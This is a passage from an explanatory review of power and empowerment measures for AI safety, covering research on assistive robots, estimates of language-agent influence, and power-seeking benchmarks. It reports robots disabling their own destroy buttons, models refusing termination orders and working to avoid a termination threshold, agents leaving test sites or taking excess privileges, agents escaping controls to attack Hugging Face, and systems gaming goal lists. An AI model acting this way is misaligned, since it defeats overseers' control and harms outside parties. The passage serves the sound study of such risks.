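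Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to maximise L outright, because the formula probably misses some aspects of power and the robot's model may be wrong. Instead, the robot chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. An action that scores one bit higher is 2^β times as likely, where β is an adjustable parameter. With β at 1, it is twice as likely. This gives some protection against small errors, but if a mistake in the model made a terrible action score 20 bits higher than the alternative, the robot would be about a million times as likely to choose it.

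### What the objective would encourage

A robot that maximised a person's empowerment would offer as many options as it could. Individual power, however, falls when there are too many options, because people pick the wrong one more often. If a person is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, and ζ is 2, Heitzig and Potham's formula puts the best number of options at about six.

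The robot may also check with the person before it acts. It does best to ask for one confirmation if the person gives the wrong order one time in ten, the person's γ is 0.99, and the robot considers only the person's present power. By their formula, one confirmation raises the person's capability from 0.89 to 0.96, and a second would lower it slightly because of the delay.

The result for off switches is less comforting, because in a model with one person, a pause button and a destroy button, the robot usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button. It does this because the person can do more with its help, and destroying it would end that help for good. Omohundro's chess robot resisted being unplugged so that it could keep playing chess, whereas this robot would resist being destroyed in order to preserve the person's power. If someone wanted to destroy the robot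 because its model was faulty, the robot would use that same faulty model to decide whether to let them.

Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another when true ones would make cooperation harder, or gain more power for itself than for the people it serves. They reply that these effects occur only when they increase human power as L measures it, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. But this reply depends on L being a sound measure, and the behaviour might be a reason to doubt that it is. An earlier paper on the approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), suggested that such systems might be safer than ones that maximise an external reward. It also called for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make a system fail.

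People's scores also fail to reflect how much they depend on the robot, because the scores are based on what the robot is expected to do. If the machine at the waterworks could cut off the whole town, but the model predicts that it never will, the residents keep their full score. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume a small chance that it will start acting at random, or even minimising people's power. Dependence on the robot would then lower the residents' scores, by an amount that depends on the probability someone chooses.

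### From reaching goals to having influence

Individual power and empowerment are connected, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues work out how. With the intermediate step put back, their chain of inequalities is

B ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

As before, B is the floor that individual power sets, and goal revelation is what an observer could learn about the person's goal. Realised influence is the information that the actions the person actually chooses carry into later events.

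The proof of the lowest step imagines an observer who sees which goal came true and guesses that the person was pursuing it. If people usually reach their goals, the guess is usually right, so events must contain information about the goal. For N equally likely goals, no two of which can come true together, the floor is

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

where e = 1 − 2^I/N is the highest error rate the observer could have, and h(e) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability e. If e is no better than random guessing, B is zero.

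The middle step holds because a goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so events can't contain more information about the goal than about the person's actions. The last step follows almost immediately, because empowerment is a maximum over possible ways of acting, and the person's actual way of acting is one of them.

Individual power itself isn't part of the chain. The switch with the loose wire leaves the lamp in the wrong state one time in ten, so a person who wants light gets it 90% of the time, and so does a person who wants darkness. With an exponent of 1, individual power is log₂ 1.8, or 0.85 bits, which is more than the switch's empowerment of 0.53 bits. The floor, 1 − h(0.1), is also 0.53 bits.

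Reaching goals therefore guarantees some revelation, which in turn guarantees some influence. If all N goals are certain to succeed when pursued, the guaranteed minimum rises to log₂ N, the most that events could reveal. However, raising a person's empowerment does not guarantee that they can reach their goals, and this reverse guarantee is the one we would want for safety.

### Nine bits of nothing useful

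Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a robot that can give a person one of two interfaces for three steps. The person has one of four goals. The first interface has seven toggles that the person can flip freely, but the robot blocks every move toward a goal. The second lets the person move to any of the goals, but the toggles don't respond.

On the board, the person can flip one of seven toggles or none at each of three steps, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, or 9 bits. With the helpful interface, the person can go to one of four goals at one of three steps, or never go, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13, or 3.70 bits.

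| | Toggle board | Helpful interface |
|---|---|---|
| Courses of events | 512 | 13 |
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Goals within reach | none of 4 | all 4 |

A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the board, leaving the person unable to reach any goal. The difference in empowerment between the two options grows with the number of steps. Over 100 steps, the board gives the person 300 bits of empowerment, while the helpful interface gives about 8.6.

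Empowerment still wrongly ranks the board above the helpful interface if we count only final states, as most earlier work does, instead of whole courses of events. Three steps on the board can end in 64 different settings, or 6 bits, while the helpful interface can end in five states, or 2.32 bits.

The example is artificial, but most environments also contain far more things to control than goals worth having. People care whether a room is clean, for example, and not where each speck of dust lies. But in Du and colleagues' grid world, moving around freely was almost the same as being able to reach a goal, which probably explains much of why empowerment did so well there.

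### The right information and the wrong drink

Rewarding goal revelation instead would avoid the toggle board, which reveals nothing about what the person wants, but it fails in a different way. Suppose a machine has a button for tea and a button for coffee. Nine times in ten it serves the right drink, and otherwise it shows an error message. Now somebody swaps the wires, so that each button produces the other drink.

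If people keep pressing the button for the drink they want after the wiring is swapped, an observer who knows about the swap can infer their wishes as well as before, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits. But the chance of getting the right drink falls from 90% to zero, and the floor B falls from 0.53 bits to zero. Empowerment, like goal revelation, doesn't change, because each button still has its own distinct effect.

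With a drinks machine, people would soon learn to press the other button, and the harm would disappear. The proof assumes they don't adapt, which is more realistic for a button people press once, in an emergency, than for one they use every morning.

Goal revelation can be perfect even when a system deliberately frustrates people. If a waiter with four dishes brings every customer the three they didn't order, he reveals each order completely, which is two bits. But if each of a hundred goals calls for one of the same two behaviours, events can reveal at most one bit, however well people do.

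To allow for goals that overlap, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another floor from two rates. One is how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing, p, and the other is how often they would achieve a goal by chance, q:

goal revelation ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

If people succeed 80% of the time and would succeed 15% of the time by chance, events carry at least 1.5 bits of information about their goals. The waiter's customers never succeed, which is far below chance, yet the formula still gives a high number, so one has to look at the success rate p as well as the total.

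### Fifty thousand random states

These counterexamples show what can go wrong, but not how often the measures disagree in ordinary cases. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person had eight actions, each of which could lead to any of five outcomes, with randomly drawn probabilities. Any outcome could be the person's goal, and they took the action most likely to achieve it.

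The chain held in all 50,000 states. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Individual power averaged 1.228, which again shows that it doesn't belong in the chain.

The researchers then ranked the states in each environment by each measure. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of states that appear in the same order in two rankings minus the share that appear in opposite orders.

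| Measures compared | Rank correlation (τ) | Same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and the floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and the floor | 0.58 | not reported |

A correlation of 0.58 means the two measures put about 79% of pairs of states in the same order. Because the floor rises with individual power, empowerment ranks states by people's ability to reach their goals with roughly the same accuracy.

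Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the agreement on the best state to a coin flip, which slightly understates it, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time. Even when the measures disagreed, they were usually close. The state with the highest floor was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

The researchers acknowledge, though, that their set-up makes agreement likely. Every outcome is a goal, so there are no useless toggles, and the person's actions are never scrambled. Adding useless toggles or scrambled actions could remove the agreement entirely. The measures also agreed less as the environments grew, and most real situations are much larger than these environments. The correlation between empowerment and goal revelation was 0.86 with three goals and four actions, and 0.70 with eight goals and twelve actions.

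### The person next to the user

All of these results concern one person and one robot. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also cite, measures the loss to other people that *When Empowerment Disempowers* described. It uses small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander walk to goals, and whenever they reach one, a new goal appears elsewhere. Boxes and walls get in their way, and the assistant can move the boxes.

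The researchers generated 100 random layouts of 5 by 5 squares for each of four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant either to raise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither reward included the bystander. After training, they compared the bystander's empowerment over three steps with its level when the assistant acted at random. They used a version of empowerment that leaves out the maximum and measures how much influence people have as they actually behave. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

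| What the assistant could do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The 27–56% that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite is therefore the range for assistants that maximised the user's empowerment. Some of these assistants stayed on the bystander's goal or built a narrow passage and stood in it. In other layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because opening the corner didn't help the user.

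The assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it came near the user. Those that maximised empowerment mostly didn't. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the empowerment formula already treated the bystander as moving at random, so freezing it gained the user little. Comparing these assistants with one that acts at random may also make them look better than they are. The random assistant presumably freezes the bystander now and then, so it is easier to beat.

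The percentages count any loss, however small, so they don't measure how much the bystanders lost. In most of the layouts with the two more capable assistants, the bystander lost nothing when the assistant raised the user's empowerment. But nothing in the assistant's reward would have stopped it if the bystander's loss had been large.

Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the sum of both people's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user received a significantly lower reward. Heitzig and Potham's formula for P would protect a bystander more than a sum does, because it gives the most weight to whoever has the least power, but only if the robot's model includes the bystander. Somebody has to decide who counts, and at a large scale Heitzig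 and Potham expect the same disputes that economists have about whose welfare to include.

### Who writes the list of goals

A robot that maximises individual power avoids the toggle board only because the list of goals leaves out the toggles. Suppose the list also contained a goal for each of the 64 settings that the board can end in. Without discounting, the board would then score log₂ 64, or 6 bits. The helpful interface would score log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, for the four real goals and the one setting in which the toggles are stuck. The robot would therefore choose the board, just like one that maximised empowerment.

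Heitzig and Potham require only that every state of the world satisfies at least one goal on the list. A designer could meet this condition with one broad goal that covers all the toggle settings or with a separate goal for each, and that choice determines which interface ranks higher. Heitzig and Potham hope that AI developers could derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general, without collecting data on any particular person. This would be less intrusive, but the list would reflect the goals described in the training data and might omit those of groups who rarely appear in them.

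A missing goal matters because the robot can make it unattainable without lowering anyone's score. If the list doesn't include switching the robot off, for example, the robot can disable its off switch and the scores stay the same. Adding an easy goal is also a mistake, because it raises the score without giving anyone more power. Removing an unattainable goal changes nothing, since its term in the sum is already zero.

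This becomes dangerous if the system that benefits from a high score can influence the list. For example, if a developer trains the list of goals and the model of human behaviour together with the rest of the system, training could favour a list full of trivial goals, or a model in which people make fewer mistakes than they really do. Heitzig and Potham warn of "convenient" goal sets and world models that amount to wishful thinking. This is a form of Goodhart's law in which the system can raise its score without changing anything in the world.

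One advantage of individual power over objectives that reward satisfying people's wishes is that it doesn't depend on what people currently want, so a robot gains nothing by persuading them to want less. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals are likely and gives those more weight. Trivial goals would then count for little, but the robot might guess wrong and put a block on the one thing the person wanted, which is the risk Du and colleagues were trying to avoid.

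Keeping the list out of the optimiser's reach would be a more direct safeguard. People outside the development team could write the list, and the developer could lock it before training. The writers would still have to foresee which abilities people will need, including ones that nobody has yet thought to protect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues leave the gaming of goal lists, and a possible repair, to a companion manuscript. They do not call empowerment, goal revelation or individual power a safe objective on its own. They recommend using the floor based on success rates only to monitor a system, because rewarding the system for scoring well on the measure would corrupt the measurement.

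## Can these measures be applied to current AI systems?

Every score so far was calculated for a fully specified world, with a list of states and the probability of each move between them. Today's AI agents come with no such description. Most are language models (programs that learn to predict text) that developers have connected to tools, so some of what the model writes runs as a command, opens a web page or sends an email.

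### What the calculation needs

To calculate such an agent's empowerment exactly, a researcher would need to list the states its computer and surroundings could be in, know the probability that each action leads to each state, and search over every way of choosing actions. Calculating POWER would require the same list and probabilities, plus a distribution over reward functions and the optimal policy for each one.

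Even listing the possible states is infeasible. A one-kilobyte file can have about 10²⁴⁶⁶ different contents, and the agent's prospects also depend on the websites it can visit and the people who read its emails. Listing the actions is also difficult. The agent in the 10 by 10 maze had five moves, whereas a 100-character command using 95 possible symbols has about 10¹⁹⁸ versions. Most of these are gibberish, but nobody has a list of the meaningful ones.

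Nobody knows the probabilities of an action's outcomes either. If an agent emails a supplier to ask for a refund, the outcome depends on the supplier. The search must also be repeated for each state because, as *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) explains, each state is an independent optimisation problem.

A researcher can shorten the list by merging states, for example by recording only whether a server is up or down. The score then depends on which states are merged, as it did with the garden and its flower beds. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* therefore requires researchers to report the level of detail and hold it fixed when they compare systems.

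Counting tools is much easier. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMCP*, define a language-model agent's power in a state as the set of actions available to it there, which in practice means its tools. But if we count tools, an agent with ten tools for reading ten calendars has more power than an agent with one tool that runs any command. Wang and colleagues identify danger with separate labels instead of the size of the set. They label a state critical if some action could lead from it to a catastrophic failure, and unsafe if the failure has happened or has become unavoidable.

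Another approach keeps the maximum but narrows the search. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), the agent learns a range of skills, each of which is a policy, and its empowerment is the number of bits that its choice of skill can carry into future states. This search can miss a skill, so a low result might only mean that the search failed. The agent also needs somewhere to practise, which is a problem for harmful skills such as breaking into a bank.

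### Estimating influence from records

Most attempts with language models drop the maximum and measure how much an agent's actual choices affect what happens later. This is "effective empowerment", the kind of measure that the experiments with bystanders used:

effective empowerment = average over visited states of I(action; later state | current state)

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies empowerment to a person who writes with an assistant's help. Over a single step, the person's influence can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will write next, which a language model can estimate from the text so far. After "Yours sincer", there is hardly any uncertainty, so the person loses little influence by letting the assistant finish the word.

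*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) applies the idea to the agents themselves. Its program, EELMA, takes records of what an agent saw and did and converts each piece of text into a list of numbers. Texts that describe the same state, such as "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2", should get similar lists. A program that only counted strings would treat them as two states.

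EELMA then learns to pick out the situation that really followed from a set that includes situations from other runs. It does this once with only the current situation to go on, and once with the agent's action as well. If the action makes the future easier to recognise, the action had some influence. The quantity that EELMA approximates at each step is

log₂ [P(later state | current state, action) / P(later state | current state)]

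For example, if knowing which link an agent clicked raises the probability of a later page from 1/8 to 1/2, the click contributes 2 bits. The estimate is the average of these contributions over all the records.

Song and colleagues tested EELMA in grid worlds and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate the correct values. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the correct values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. When they randomly reworded the descriptions, the average error in the grid world was 0.30 bits for counting strings and 0.05 bits for EELMA.

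The results for the reworded puzzle are less clear. The main comparison gives EELMA an error of 0.13 bits, but an appendix gives its average estimate as 0.025 bits when the correct average was 0.295. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the appendix describes the loss of accuracy as substantial.

### What the estimates track

Song and colleagues propose effective empowerment as a proxy for general capability. They adapt a proof that high effective empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward for a far-sighted and roughly rational agent whose possible goals are spread evenly over states. This brings the measure close to POWER, which also averages over goals.

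They tested the proposal with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B in WebArena, a set of tasks on websites that imitate real ones. On three of the four kinds of site, agents with higher empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

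Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. With this few data points, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation at least that far from zero more than 10% of the time. But simpler measures, such as the variety of states an agent visited, had correlations of at most 0.16.

τ-bench, a test of customer service with tools, shows how the estimate can go wrong. On airline tasks, the smallest of three Qwen models scored 0.59 bits and the largest 0.74, in line with their performance. On retail tasks the order reversed. All three models failed nearly every task, and the smaller ones invented tool calls that didn't exist. Each invented call produced its own error message, so the action did predict what came next, and EELMA counted that as influence.

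The most interesting case for safety is Qwen on the copy of Reddit. It did badly at the tasks but had a fairly high empowerment score. In 43 of 106 runs it left the test site, mostly for the real Reddit. Song and colleagues say these departures artificially inflated the score, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure capability at the tasks. But leaving the test site matters for containment, and the score reflected it. The cause was probably confusion, since about a fifth of the outside visits went to a blank page.

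In another test, the agent had to log in before it could manage a shop. GPT-4o did so in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. (Real mutual information can't be negative, so the negative value is an estimation error.) This suggests that EELMA could flag when an agent gains access to a system, but it can't show whether the agent was entitled to that access. Here the instructions told the agent where to find the passwords, and a stolen password that opened the same pages would presumably score about the same.

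None of these experiments measured harm. Song and colleagues compare their scores with task reward and recommend using them alongside explicit safety checks. They acknowledge that the scores leave out influence over other people's beliefs and decisions.

Dropping the maximum also means that effective empowerment leaves out abilities an agent has but never uses in the recorded runs, such as logging in as an administrator. Like the machine determined to contaminate a town's water, an agent that always takes the same action in a given state scores zero there, whatever the action does. In practice, agents' actions vary because researchers give them different tasks, so the score depends partly on the mix of tasks.

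### Watching what agents take

Other researchers observe what agents do when they could take more than they need, instead of applying the formulas. An early example is MACHIAVELLI, a set of games published by Pan and colleagues in 2023 and also used by Overman and Bayati. The agent chooses from a menu of actions, some of them unethical, and earns rewards for reaching goals. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes an agent's power score as the sum of its effects on physical energy, money, other people's well-being and social status, averaged over several runs. Unlike POWER, which measures what an agent could still achieve, this score measures the influence it has already used.

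According to *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained by reward without ethical constraints were the best at reaching their goals in these games and also behaved unethically most often. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving ethically. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models are old and an agent that picks from a menu can only do things the game's writers thought of.

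Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, gave agents much more freedom by putting language models in charge of an isolated Linux computer and letting them run their own commands. They count an agent as power-seeking if it tries to gain resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what its task requires. For example, if the task is to create an account that lets an auditor read the system's logs, an agent that also gives itself permanent administrator rights has gone beyond the task.

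Seven models each worked through the same ten tasks in a row, ten times in each of four conditions, which makes 2,800 tasks. In some conditions, the instructions threatened to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests. In some, they warned that people would review its work for shortcuts. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the records and flagged this share of tasks as power-seeking:

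| | No warning about review | Warning about review |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| Threat of termination | 1.00% | 2.14% |

Each condition covers 700 tasks, so the largest difference is eight tasks, too few to show that the threat or the warning had any effect.

Human reviewers confirmed 40 of the 51 flagged cases, or 1.4% of all tasks. The next table gives each model's corrected rate and its average score, from 0 to 1, for refusing an order to abandon a task. The order came as a security alert with a code that had appeared in the model's instructions.

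| Model | Power-seeking, corrected | Refusing the order |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0 |

Azarm and colleagues recorded the refusals separately and left them out of the power-seeking rates, although their own definition includes evading oversight and resisting termination. If refusals counted, Claude Opus 4.6 would go from the third-highest rate, at about 1%, to by far the highest. One argument for excluding them is that the alert arrived as an ordinary user message and the model took it for an attempt to trick it, which is a reasonable suspicion for a system administrator.

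The highest rate in the middle column, Gemini 2.5 Pro's, is also hard to interpret. The model could see the names of later tasks and often started on one before anyone had assigned it, guessing what it involved. Azarm and colleagues think some of this was hallucination rather than strategy. By contrast, when Claude Opus 4.6 was threatened with termination and its pass rate fell below 70%, it went back to repair earlier tasks and wrote that it was doing so to stay above the threshold.

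Power-seeking was more common in long tasks. The rate was 8.7% in tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% in those that took five or fewer. Since no task could last more than 25 turns, the low overall rate may not apply to agents that work for days.

The judge could also have missed cases. In a separate check, it flagged all 40 runs in which the researchers had told a model to seek power, but such runs are easy to spot. The reviewers found no missed cases among the unflagged runs they sampled, and Azarm and colleagues assumed there were none among all 2,749 unflagged runs. If 1% of those runs were missed cases, there would be 27 cases on top of the 40.

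### The same word for different things

*SysAdmin* defines power-seeking differently from the theorems. Turner and colleagues' definition compares the POWER of the states that actions lead to, while *SysAdmin* compares what an agent takes with what its task requires. An agent that takes the administrator rights it needs to repair a server gains options, so its POWER would probably rise, but the benchmark doesn't count this against it. Copying a folder of private messages that the agent has no use for does count against it, although the copy may barely change which goals the agent could reach. A low rate of power-seeking in *SysAdmin* is therefore not evidence against the theorems, and a high rate would not confirm them.

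Tests of how models behave also disagree with one another. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), eleven models chose between tools with more and less privilege, meaning permission to read and change things, when either kind could do the job. The models often chose more privilege than they needed, and did so more often after a tool had failed. *FORTIS* (2026) also finds that models take excessive privilege under ordinary conditions. Its ten models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

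The gap between these findings and the 1.4% in *SysAdmin* is probably largely due to differences in what each test counts. Azarm and colleagues told their judge to ignore unneeded administrator commands if using them was standard practice, whereas the other tests count behaviour close to this.

Much of this behaviour may have little to do with wanting power. In *FORTIS*, models that had to change several items often chose a tool that could change everything instead of using a narrower tool several times. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) compared five conditions in 544 scenarios. Labels that showed each tool's privilege reduced premature use of the riskier tools in every model that had used them at a measurable rate, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not. Some of the agents apparently had not known which tool was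 riskier. An agent that chooses a tool out of ignorance or convenience can still take too much access, but labelling the tools may be enough to prevent this.

### The wrong environment

An incident in July 2026 shows how much an agent's environment can differ from what its developers intended. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing its models' hacking skills behind controls meant to cut them off from the internet. The models got past those controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

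A POWER or empowerment score computed on the intended environment would have left out the other agents and Hugging Face, which were part of the actual environment. This is an inference from the two accounts, not a finding of METR or OpenAI. An estimate from records, like EELMA's, might have reflected the change, but only after the agents had started finding ways out of the intended environment.

### What developers and laws use instead

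No law or developer's safety framework appears to use POWER, empowerment or individual power as a criterion, although a company could be doing so internally. Evaluators use more ordinary evidence. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR judged the risk that people would catastrophically lose control of OpenAI's GPT-5 or its near-term successors. METR measured what the model could do and used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs that it was underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to reveal whether those results were misleading.

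Developers' own tests are similar. Azarm and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test their models for both capabilities and propensities, meaning what a system tends to do. They cite sources that call for propensity tests, including the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, a 2025 California law on large AI developers. They adopt a definition of loss of control that covers situations where AI systems operate outside set limits and people can't reliably correct them or shut them down. This is closer to disempowerment than to a high power score for the agent.

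Regulators would understandably prefer behavioral evidence, because an inspector can check whether an agent stopped when someone told it to. A rule that set a maximum POWER would require a number that nobody can calculate for a deployed system, and nobody could say what the maximum should be.

### A study that would test the link

To find out whether power scores predict harm, researchers would have to measure both in the same agents. *SafetyDrift* (2026) is a partial example of how to do this. It sorts the stages of an agent's run into states, estimates how likely each state is to lead to a safety violation, and uses those estimates to issue warnings. The warnings caught 94.7% of violations, an average of 3.7 steps ahead, with false alarms in 11.8% of safe cases. *SafetyDrift* did not use a power score, but researchers could test one in a similar way.

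The researchers would decide in advance how to describe states. They would calculate each score from the early part of a run and count only harm that came later, because otherwise the harmful act could itself raise the score, as leaving the test site did for Qwen. People who didn't know the scores would judge the harm, such as destroyed files, leaked private data or ignored orders to stop.

A study would have to vary access and disposition separately. For example, it could test six models, each at four levels of access. If harm rose with the empowerment score in only some of the models, the score would be measuring capacity, and whether that capacity led to harm would depend on the model. The study should also include simpler predictors, such as the number of tools and the rate of task success. If those predicted harm just as well, there would be little reason to calculate empowerment.

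Such a study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 1% and 2% at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 2,300 independent runs in each group. *SysAdmin* had 2,800 tasks, but they came from only 280 separate runs. Harsher test conditions would produce more harm and so require fewer runs, but the results would be less informative about ordinary use.

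It would also help if one team built the environments and another calculated the scores. The builders could then leave a few exits out of the description they give the scoring team, to test how accurate the scores remain when an agent finds one.
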